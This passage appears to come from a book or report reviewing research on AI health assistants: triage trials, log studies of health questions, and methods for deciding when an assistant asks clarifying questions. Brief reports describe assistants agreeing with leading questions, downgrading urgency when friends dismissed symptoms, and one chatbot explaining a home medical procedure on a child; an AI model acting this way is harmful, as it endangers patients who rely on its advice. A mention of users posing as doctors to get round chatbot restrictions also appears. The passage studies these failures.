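The trial by Bean and colleagues, the source of some of the earlier headache examples, measured how much goes wrong when members of the public ask the questions. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios, choosing an action and naming the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

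When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using an assistant, and was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

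The results for choosing an action were less dramatic. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3 per cent of cases, and their users in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Because the models themselves were often wrong, even a user who reported every symptom and followed the advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

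### Where the right answer got lost

Because the models alone were nearly perfect at naming conditions, the conversations show roughly where accuracy was lost. A relevant condition came up in 65.7 per cent of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0 per cent with Llama 3 and 73.2 per cent with Command R+. On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model had named a relevant condition. At least another 34, more than half of the total loss, were lost after the model had named one but before the user gave a final answer.

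Missing information explains much of the first loss. Of the 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with an incomplete message, and in nine of those the user never added any symptoms. The participants had the symptoms in writing, so they didn't have to notice or remember them, but they still had to judge which ones to mention. One user held information back on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it later.

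The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model wrote about an incidental term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it began with a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. One model recommended part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Some users noticed such errors and redirected the conversation despite their lack of medical training.

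At the second loss, users had little way of knowing which advice was good. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0 per cent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. They would have done almost as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random. A librarian in Taylor's interviews had noticed something similar among chemists and engineers who received several conflicting figures. The librarian estimated that about 1 per cent of them evaluated the sources, while the rest took the first figure, averaged them all, or chose the one that best fitted their own.

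Better questions from the assistant would therefore have addressed only part of the problem. The users also needed fewer wrong suggestions and some indication of which suggestion to take seriously.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients, and felt neither pain nor fear. Real patients may take more care, and they can check their own bodies when an assistant asks about them. But they don't start with a written list of their symptoms, so they may leave out even more. The scenarios also mainly covered common conditions, which people might recognise without help.

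### What newer models change

The figures above come from old models, and newer ones do much better when researchers test them on their own. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 recommended an acceptable level of care in 88.7 per cent of its 150 responses to questions about breathing problems. It recommended too little care in 4.7 per cent of all responses and in 4 of the 50 high-risk ones. The improvement over the older models' 56.3 per cent is probably real, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the older one came from different cases and a stricter standard.

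Better models could reduce both losses. An assistant that makes fewer wrong suggestions gives its users an easier choice, and one that asks about the right symptoms relies less on users to volunteer them. Trials with people are needed to show whether this happens in practice, but they remain scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review of published research, identified ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. Most of their evidence came from people's own reports of how they used chatbots and what they thought of them. Experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on what people said they would do.

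A trial with medical students shows that a person and a model can work well together. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students used a language model and 34 did not. Students with the model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with the model were right, and none of those without it were. These students already knew how to describe a case and had some basis for judging the model's suggestions. The tasks were too different from those in the trial by Bean and colleagues to attribute the whole difference in results between the two trials to knowledge, but the difference is what we would expect if Taylor's account is right.

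### Exams and simulated users

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions, so Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores would have predicted how well users did in their study. They selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a standard set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users answered the scenario correctly. Across scenarios, exam scores and users' results were largely unrelated.

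An exam question contains all the relevant facts, so this result is not very surprising. A simulated user, a language model playing the part of a person, seems to offer a more realistic test because it has to hold a conversation. The researchers gave simulated patients the same scenarios and had them consult the same three assistants, ten times for each combination, or 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right action 57.3 per cent of the time, both considerably more often than the real participants.

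The simulations gave little indication of which scenarios or assistants caused real users the most trouble, which would have made them useful even though their scores were too optimistic. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did, while real people given the same scenario varied a great deal.

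A likely reason is that a language model playing a patient tends to pass on what its instructions contain in clear sentences, and it reads the whole reply. More careful instructions can make it terser or more forgetful, but the designer then has to decide in advance what real people leave out, which is one of the things the designer should learn from the test.

Researchers continue to use simulated patients because they are cheap, quick and safe. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a framework for evaluating emergency triage tools, used GPT-5.2 as the triage tool, the patient and one of the judges, though people also scored the results. Such a test can show that a tool fails to ask about chest pain. It is much weaker evidence that people will answer the question properly or act on the advice. When one model plays every role, the
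simulated patient may also share the tool's tendencies and miss the same things.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported on its triage, meaning its judgment of how urgently someone needs care. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 per cent of the emergencies. It recommended too much care in 65 per cent of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

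Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the first figure depends heavily on how the test worked. The prompt required the assistant to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to an emergency department now. It also told the assistant to use only the information in the message and to choose an option even if it would normally ask a question first. The 52 per cent also came from only four of the 60 cases, two describing asthma attacks and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Of the 33 under-triaged responses, 28 concerned asthma.

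In a first experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times as a multiple-choice question and 25 times as a question to answer in their own words. With multiple choice, GPT-5.2 sent the patient to an emergency department 4 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both did so all 25 times when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded from such results that natural conversation restores the models' performance.

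The second experiment did not support that conclusion. It tested six models, none of them ChatGPT Health, on the original 60 cases, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

| How the case was put and answered | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt, answered with a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording without the test instructions, answered freely | 80.6% | 35% |
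| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answered freely | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answered with a letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free-text answers now did slightly worse than multiple-choice letters, and much worse on the emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim about natural conversation and now argue that the form of the answer can raise or lower the measured error.

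Every free answer that counted as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor soon, and many set conditions for going to hospital. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get medical care the same day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the person couldn't do the tests. The language models that graded the answers scored this as C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours, because their instructions were to ignore the conditions. A doctor who reviewed 23 of the answers rated 20 as safe. Of all the free answers, 60 per cent made emergency care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37 per cent asked the patient a question, but the test allowed no reply.

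The reply makes a good case that 52 per cent is not a stable measure of how often such assistants miss emergencies, but it does not show that the advice works. "Get seen today, and go to hospital if your ketones are high" is a reasonable first message to someone who owns a meter, reads the whole sentence and acts on it. The trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that many people would not meet all three conditions. The different formats also produced different answers, so the experiment can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the graders scored it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations in which researchers write the patient's replies beforehand, which would let the model ask its questions without a simulated patient. That would test the model better, but it still would not include a user.

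### What people ask in real conversations

Trials and conversation logs have nearly opposite strengths. In a trial, the researchers know the right answer and what each person left out, and random assignment lets them measure what the assistant changed. But the researchers choose the problem, so they can't learn what people would have asked on their own. Logs contain real questions in people's own words, but they rarely show whether the person was ill, what the person left out, or what the person did afterwards.

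Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and found about 11,000 in English in which people seemed to want health information. The users' messages averaged 24 tokens, or somewhat fewer than 24 words. In 55 per cent of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the assistant learned nothing more from them after its first reply. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, including describing their situation.

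Paruchuri and colleagues could identify missing context in a log only when a user supplied it later. One person asked how to lower a lab test result, then mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said that nothing could be done about it. Missing context is hard to count because users who never supply such details look the same in a log as users who had nothing to add.

A person who asks a leading question, such as "Will this drug work for my condition?", has already chosen a treatment instead of asking what would work best. About 23 per cent of messages seeking treatment advice were leading in this way, and such questions can encourage an assistant to agree. Many are harmless because the drug is a sensible choice. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of these questions. One judged that 26 asked about inappropriate treatments and the other judged that 28 did, but they agreed on only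 18. In one conversation, a parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home, and the chatbot explained how to do it after saying that only professionals should.

A language model did most of the sorting and labelling, and people checked samples. Some of the supposed patients may be students or researchers, and some users pretend to be doctors to get around a chatbot's restrictions. People who know their conversations will become public may also avoid raising their most private problems. The percentages therefore suggest that these patterns are common, but they are not reliable estimates for all users.

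### Long requests that say little

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) studied "articulation", the way someone phrases a request as distinct from its subject. They collected 16,447 opening messages from three public collections, all from people who wanted help with a decision of their own. A language model scored each message on features such as how specific it was, how many separate requirements it contained and whether it named alternatives. The researchers then used statistical methods to reduce these features to six dimensions and group the messages into six styles. The boundaries between the styles are gradual, but the styles appeared across subjects and in all three collections.

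In one style of message, which made up 11 per cent of the total, people describe their circumstances at length but give little usable information and never quite say what they want. It resembles Taylor's second level, the rambling account of an undefined problem. Another style is just as vague but short and personal. The models asked a clarifying question in 11.9 per cent of replies to the short, vague messages, 8.1 per cent of replies to the long ones and 6.7 per cent of replies to ordinary messages. The difference between the long and ordinary messages was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for subject, length and model.

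The long messages seldom got a direct answer either. By the researchers' measure, 19 per cent did, compared with 44 per cent of the short, vague ones and 67 per cent of the ordinary ones. Possibly a long message looks complete, so the gap in it is less obvious. Even among the short, vague messages, about 88 per cent received no question in reply.

The figures for direct answers need some caution because one of the two people who checked the labels at first agreed with the language model no better than chance, and agreement remained modest under a stricter rule. Both people's labels still showed the difference between long, vague messages and the others. The study also cannot show that rephrasing a request would improve the answer, since people who write differently may want different things. Baek and colleagues excluded health questions because safety rules affect how models answer them,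 so the results don't apply directly to someone describing symptoms.

They also looked only at opening messages, and people often explain their needs over several. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message in each of 180 real conversations twice, once with the earlier messages and once without them. In an estimated 44.7 per cent of cases, the two answers differed enough to change what the user might do. Adding a summary of up to 160 words reduced this to 30.8 per cent. Another language model judged the differences, and the sample left out high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests. Even so, any log study or test that treats a single message as the user's question may miss much of what the person wanted.

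### The preformulation gap

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or misleading complaint and a problem that a clinician could act on. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. Most medical tests of language models skip it, because they start with a case that someone has already written up. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

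Researchers wrote four cases that begin with messages like "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and reveal the danger in later messages. In that example, the patient later reveals that they have diabetes, skipped their insulin and are breathing strangely, which suggests ketoacidosis. The researchers tested each case on three models that approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the patient mentioned a sore leg that they had maybe pulled, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a blood clot. Only the message "chest hurt" led all three to start with emergency warnings and questions.

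The models had the necessary knowledge. Once the patient revealed the skipped insulin or the swollen calf, all of them recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care. The early advice still matters because a person who reads that they probably have food poisoning may close the chat before revealing anything else. Many of the early replies included questions, but in the same message as the advice. In a separate example from ChatGPT itself, the question about existing medical conditions came near the end, after lists of symptoms, bland foods and warning signs.

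Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies offered home care too early. But the models did not always ask the right questions. In further runs, a simulated patient gave medical information only when the model asked for it. Diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it, until the script had the patient mention the skipped insulin. In the calf case, the patient's long car journey came up in all six conversations. Long journeys are a well-known cause of clots, so they are natural to ask about when someone has a sore leg. A model that accepts the patient's explanation of food poisoning has less reason to ask about diabetes.

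Other people's explanations can mislead an assistant too. Hua and colleagues note that in the evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health's recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when the prompt included a statement that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high with such a statement, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6. This concern remains after the reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. When they ran all 16 variations of two of the emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did so in only 7 variations of one and 9 of the other. Claude Opus was particularly inconsistent when the prompt included such a statement.

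The four cases by Hua and colleagues demonstrate these mistakes but can't show how often assistants make them. The researchers wrote the cases to invite a premature answer and ran each one once per model and condition. They included no cases in which the vomiting really was food poisoning, so the results don't show how often an assistant that always asks first would delay people who needed only simple advice.

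## When an assistant should ask a clarifying question

A clarifying question is one an assistant asks to learn what the user wants or what their situation is. An assistant that advises too early may send someone with a dangerous headache to bed, while one that always asks first delays people whose problem is simple. To decide whether to ask, the assistant has to weigh the user's time against the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting.

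### Ask, answer, or answer and invite correction

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The user could mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. The assistant can ask which film they mean, name one actor and say nothing more, or name one actor and say which film it has assumed so that the user can correct it.

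Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the user means the 1947 film and a 40 per cent chance that they mean the remake. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth nothing. Answering a question costs the user 0.1 in time and effort, and making a correction costs 0.2. If the assistant asks, it always ends up with the right film:

1 − 0.1 = 0.90

If it assumes the 1947 film, it is right 60 per cent of the time, and an alert user corrects it the rest of the time:

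0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92

Answering is slightly better, because most users never have to do anything more. But suppose the user notices only 30 per cent of errors and keeps the wrong answer otherwise:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.70

Asking is now much better. With these numbers, answering would be as good as asking only if users noticed about 94 per cent of errors.

People probably notice far fewer than that. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement displayed next to the chat. One lock, for example, would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one. When the assistant had asked no questions, people pointed out the error in 38 per cent of the faulty recommendations, and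 later said they had noticed it in 50 per cent. Users may spot a misunderstood question more easily than a broken requirement, since they know what they meant. But someone who can't remember who played Santa won't know from the actor's name alone that the assistant picked the wrong film, so it helps if the assistant says which film it assumed.

In this case, the assistant could also name both actors. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, covered the possible readings so thoroughly that its immediate answers outscored every method that asked questions. Its reply about Santa covered four versions of the story. The grading did not penalise length, so it favoured this approach. Covering every reading works well when there are two and each takes a few words, but badly when each needs its own page of advice. It is impossible when the assistant has to book a ticket.

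### Why less uncertainty is not always a better outcome

Many systems ask questions until they are confident about what the user means. That is a reasonable rule only if every uncertainty matters equally. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question by its effect on the result. In slightly simplified form, the value of a question q is:

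V(q) = E<sub>o</sub>[max<sub>y</sub> E(U(y) | o)] − max<sub>y</sub> E(U(y))

Here o is the user's reply, y is what the assistant does, and U(y) is how much y is worth to the user. E is an average over everything the assistant considers possible, weighted by probability. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the reply, and the second is the best it can expect now. In the film example, the value is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, or 0.3 after subtracting the 0.1 penalty for asking.

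An assistant that chose questions by how much uncertainty they removed would ask someone with a headache which side hurts, rather than whether the pain peaked within minutes. If left and right are equally likely, the answer to the first question provides one bit of information, but it would rarely change the advice. If 1 person in 20 says yes to the second question, the answer provides only about 0.29 bits on average, because the assistant could nearly always have guessed it. However, a "yes" changes the advice from resting to calling an ambulance.

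Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the time and attention it takes, a question can't make the expected outcome worse if the assistant has the same options afterwards and uses the reply sensibly. The question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user said. Designers can therefore test a proposed question by checking whether some plausible reply would change what the assistant does.

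### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method called REVOIR, which builds on assistance games. It needs no training and works by prompting an ordinary language model in several steps. In the version for answering questions, these are:

1. The model proposes five guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as weights.
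2. The model writes five possible questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the reply of a user who meant that.
3. After each simulated reply, the model revises the guesses, drafts an answer and scores it against them. The weighted average of these scores, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking that question. REVOIR keeps the best question.
4. The model also drafts an answer to give immediately and scores it in the same way. If the user will be able to correct it, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a simulated correction.
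5. REVOIR asks its best question if that is worth more than answering immediately. Otherwise, it answers.

After a real reply, the process starts again. A message has no penalty up to a word limit, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Above the limit, the penalty rises, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

REVOIR's estimate of how often users correct mistakes is probably too high. It sets the chance of a correction at one minus the weight of the most likely guess. In the film example this is 0.4, the full chance that the answer is wrong, which amounts to assuming that the user notices every error. REVOIR would then calculate 0.92 and answer, which is the wrong choice for an inattentive user. Designers could fix this by multiplying the chance of a correction by an estimate of how often users notice mistakes.

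A small study with people supports this concern. Members of a university read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them as the user. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. In 10 cases, they accepted an answer that the simulated user had rejected. Six of those answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

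### What REVOIR achieved

The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who knew the intended meaning and a language model that graded the final answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, when the user could not correct the answer:

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
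| Reasons in words, then asks or answers | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Asks until confident of the meaning | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Asks to reduce uncertainty, allowing for costs | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR with a tight word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR with a generous word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Sees the right answer and rephrases it | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main advantage here is that it scored about as well as the other methods with half the questions or fewer. Its best score was only slightly higher than theirs. Generating 20 replies and taking a majority vote did better, at 0.564, but used more than three times as much computation. When users could correct answers, REVOIR's best version asked 2.4 questions instead of 5.6, received 1.2 corrections and scored 0.569. It was the only method that asked for less help overall when corrections were available.

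The gains were larger on a second task, planning meals in a simulated kitchen for someone with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of a new person's preferences. A model trained to ask questions on this task satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a method that asked at every opportunity. This user was simulated too, and the researchers set an extremely small penalty for each question.

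A model that reasons for longer can be less likely to ask a clarifying question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, with instructions to think and then either ask or answer. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved little and unevenly. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to whichever interpretation it had already chosen. Someone who turns up the reasoning effort to get a more careful assistant may therefore get one that is less likely to check what they meant.

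### How rarely assistants ask

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Language models asked for clarification in fewer than 11 per cent of these cases. To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers built a test called VagueBench by removing information from 4,930 complete requests in two stages. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points, focusing on its economic implications, first loses the word "summarise" and then the other details, leaving "Help me work on this article".

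Each of the seven models tested asked clarifying questions about at most 8.8 per cent of the partly vague requests and 10.8 per cent of the very vague ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, asked somewhat more often than the smaller models.

These figures show that models seldom ask, but not how often asking would have been better. VagueBench counts a question as the right response to every vague request, however much it inconveniences the user. If someone wants five bullet points on an article's economic implications, a summary is a very good guess, and asking what they want would mostly be a nuisance. Two people judged that nearly all of the vague requests called for a question, but they could see the complete version of each request and so knew exactly what was missing.

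Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions. For each training request, they mapped how the conversation could go. Each point on the map was a set of facts the assistant had learned so far. At each point, a strong model with access to the missing facts proposed several questions, and a simulated user answered them. A question that revealed new facts led to another point. Different sequences of questions led to the same point if they revealed the same facts.

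Each question's score then combines the number of facts it reveals immediately, up to a limit, with the average outcome of conversations that continue from there, minus a small penalty for every extra turn. Training makes a question more likely if it scored above the average for its point on the map. The simulated user is needed only to build the map, so training takes much less compute than running new conversations at every step.

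The training raised the share of requests on which Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, asked a question from about 2 per cent to 88 per cent for partly vague requests and 91 per cent for very vague ones. For complete requests, the share was only about 5 per cent. Simply instructing the same model to ask when necessary worked much worse. It asked questions on about 38 per cent of partly vague requests and 43 per cent of complete ones, so it asked more often without recognising when something was missing.

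The final answers also improved, but perhaps not only because of the questions. The researchers scored how well each answer covered the user's real requirements, from 0 to 1. After training, coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on partly vague requests, but it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where there was almost nothing to ask. Training must have taught the model to write answers that fit the measure better. The larger rise on very vague requests, from 0.38 to 0.67, is better evidence that the questions helped. Zhang and colleagues call their gains a likely upper bound because the simulated user cooperates with every relevant question.

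### Knowing what is missing

An assistant willing to ask may still ask the wrong thing or stop asking too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with problems for which the researchers knew exactly which missing facts would settle the answer. The problems covered logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medical decisions and the game Twenty Questions. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could request one fact at a time, and a program or another language model supplied it.

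In the logic problems, the models nearly always recognised that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model identified the exact set of missing facts in more than 40 per cent of problems with two missing, or 20 per cent of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. They solved the problems when given all the missing facts, so the difficulty was in asking for them.

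When their first question found nothing relevant but their second did, most models succeeded almost as often as when they started well. Stopping early was a more serious mistake than asking a poor first question. On the medical problems, models that asked questions in the wrong order gave worse final answers even when they eventually collected every fact. For example, whether pelvic pain is recent or long-standing determines which examination makes sense next.

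These results show a weakness in REVOIR, which looks only one question ahead. If an assistant needs two facts before its advice can change, learning only one has no value, so a method that evaluates one question at a time may ask neither. Huang and colleagues also treated every question as equally burdensome, and their users always knew the answer.

### Asking people about their own health

Most of these results come from simulated users, which do not get bored as people do. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with 163 people who asked about their own health. In the first, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried an assistant that answered immediately and one that asked several questions first. Eight preferred the one that asked first, and one of them said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

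In the second study, the assistant instead gave long answers, with questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Only 1 of 10 people directly answered any of its questions. Some had not noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. In response, the researchers put the questions in the main conversation and the assistant's best answer so far in a separate column, where people could read it at any time.

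In the final study, 130 people used this version and an ordinary assistant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without knowing which was which. The new version asked clarifying questions in 88 per cent of its first replies, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary one. People found the new version more helpful, more relevant and better suited to their situation, and had longer conversations with it about their symptoms. But they had no clear preference for which assistant to use next time. The two assistants also differed in layout, so the questions may not be the only cause of these differences. The study did not measure whether anyone got better advice. It does show that people will tolerate well-placed questions about a problem that matters to them, which a simulation could not have shown.

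### When the user cannot answer

A question is useful only if the user can answer it. In the film example, suppose the user notices 30 per cent of errors and can say which film they mean only half the time, and the assistant guesses when they can't. Asking is then worth about 0.75, compared with 0.70 for answering immediately. If users can answer less than about a third of the time, answering immediately is better.

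How the assistant words the question affects those odds. Few people can say whether they have a "thunderclap headache", but many can say how long the pain took to reach its worst. Taylor's librarians similarly asked people why they needed something. If someone can't remember how fast the pain came on, the assistant still has to advise them, and it should lean towards urgent care.

Simulated users rarely have this problem. In VagueBench, they can answer every relevant question and say things like "you decide for me" only when a question misses the point. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a user who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's results held up well even when such replies were much more common, but accuracy fell for models that simply reasoned and then asked or answered. Neither test included a user who confidently gives a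 wrong answer, which is a serious risk when people know some subjects much better than others.

### When the question suggests its answer

Suppose the assistant asks, "You mean the 1947 classic, right?" Perhaps 90 per cent of those who mean the 1947 film say yes, but so do 60 per cent of those who mean the remake, because they are in a hurry or assume there is only one film. A "yes" then raises the probability of the 1947 film only from 60 to 69 per cent. If the assistant follows the reply, it picks the right film 70 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if it guesses. The effort of answering the question exactly cancels that gain of 0.1. "Which version did you see?" takes the same effort to answer and reveals much less about which answer the assistant expects.

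The study by Zheng and colleagues shows that even neutral questions can influence users, though it did not test leading ones. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half were asked nothing. Those who answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52 per cent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 per cent for the others. They felt better understood and saw less need to double-check.

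Participants were most likely to miss errors in the parts the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60 per cent of recommendations with an error there, and 43 per cent of those with an error elsewhere. Someone who says they want to fit a lock themselves, and then reads about one they can, may feel that the matter is settled and miss the late delivery date. The participants faced no real consequences, so they may have checked less carefully than they would for their own purchases. Even so, an assistant that has asked about something should take extra care to check that part of its answer against the user's requirements, because the user has become less likely to check it.

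### When questions drive the user away

A user who leaves instead of replying to a clarifying question gets nothing. In the film example with an inattentive user, asking is worse than answering immediately if more than about one in five users leave. Data on how often users actually leave are hard to find. Many users in the health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected sent only one message, but most had probably received an answer and may have been content with it.

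Pranav and colleagues tested how many clarifying questions people will answer. Their 76 participants described a picture so that an assistant could recreate it. They could then answer up to 15 questions about the picture and stop whenever they liked, and they typically answered three. The researchers had trained one version of the assistant with simulated users, rewarding it for recovering details that a request had left out. People answered an average of 2.8 of its questions per picture, compared with 4.9 for the untrained version, and their pictures came out slightly closer to the original. They also finished in about 7 minutes instead of 9.

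The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's replies were longer too. Participants dealt with fewer questions but more text, which might suit someone at a desk better than someone typing on a phone. They were also paid and had the picture in front of them, so they could answer almost any question.

The trained assistant did better with both simulated and real users, but the simulations did not predict that real users would stop sooner with it. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, whereas the simulated users ran out of patience at random. Training with these impatient simulated users didn't even make the assistant better with other impatient simulated users.

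If the user may leave at any point, the assistant should start with the question most likely to change what they do. When delay is dangerous, it can put the advice into the question, so that a user who leaves without answering still knows what to do. For example, it could say, "If the pain reached its worst within five minutes, call 999 now. Did it?"

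## Limited attention: what people read and what they can check

Everything an assistant writes, including a clarifying question, takes up some of the user's attention. The user has to read a reply, may need to check it, and may have to interrupt other work to do so. A reply can be demanding in one of these ways but not the others. A tenant can read "Yes, you can leave after month six" in a second, but can check it only by finding the right clause in the lease. A page of arithmetic is slow to read but easy to check with a calculator. A one-line request for permission takes hardly any reading, but it can make a programmer lose track of a difficult problem.

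Reducing one demand on the user's attention can increase another. A shorter explanation takes less time to read, but it may leave out what the user needs to judge the answer. An assistant that asks for approval at every step keeps each check small but interrupts the user constantly.

### Where readers look

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of where people looked as they read chatbots' answers. The data cover 1,336 tasks by 59 people recruited through a website for small paid jobs. In each task, a person picked a topic, asked at least three questions about it and rated the answers. About ten times a second, the researchers' website logged the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where on the screen the person was looking.

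On average, people gave most attention to the early part of a response. They reached the end of short responses quickly and then reread parts of them. They moved through longer responses more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Individuals varied widely, and some barely read the response.

When two responses appeared side by side, people focused on the opening words of the right-hand one, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines in the left-hand one. Essential advice should therefore go near the top, but not necessarily in the first three words.

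People probably read less than this in ordinary use. The participants had to spend at least 90 seconds asking questions and reading, and they had to rate what they read. The researchers also checked for people who had looked at too little of the text and removed 24 participants whose summaries of the conversation were weak.

People can also look at a sentence without taking it in. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 62 people aged 18 to 30 write a public notice, such as an advertisement for a roommate, with the help of GPT-5.4. Participants spent about 22 minutes writing, then immediately answered multiple-choice questions about facts in their notices. They got 74 per cent of 1,187 questions right. Each question had four options, so someone who had missed a fact would still guess correctly a quarter of the time. Adjusting for these guesses, participants had missed or forgotten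 about a third of the facts in their own notices.
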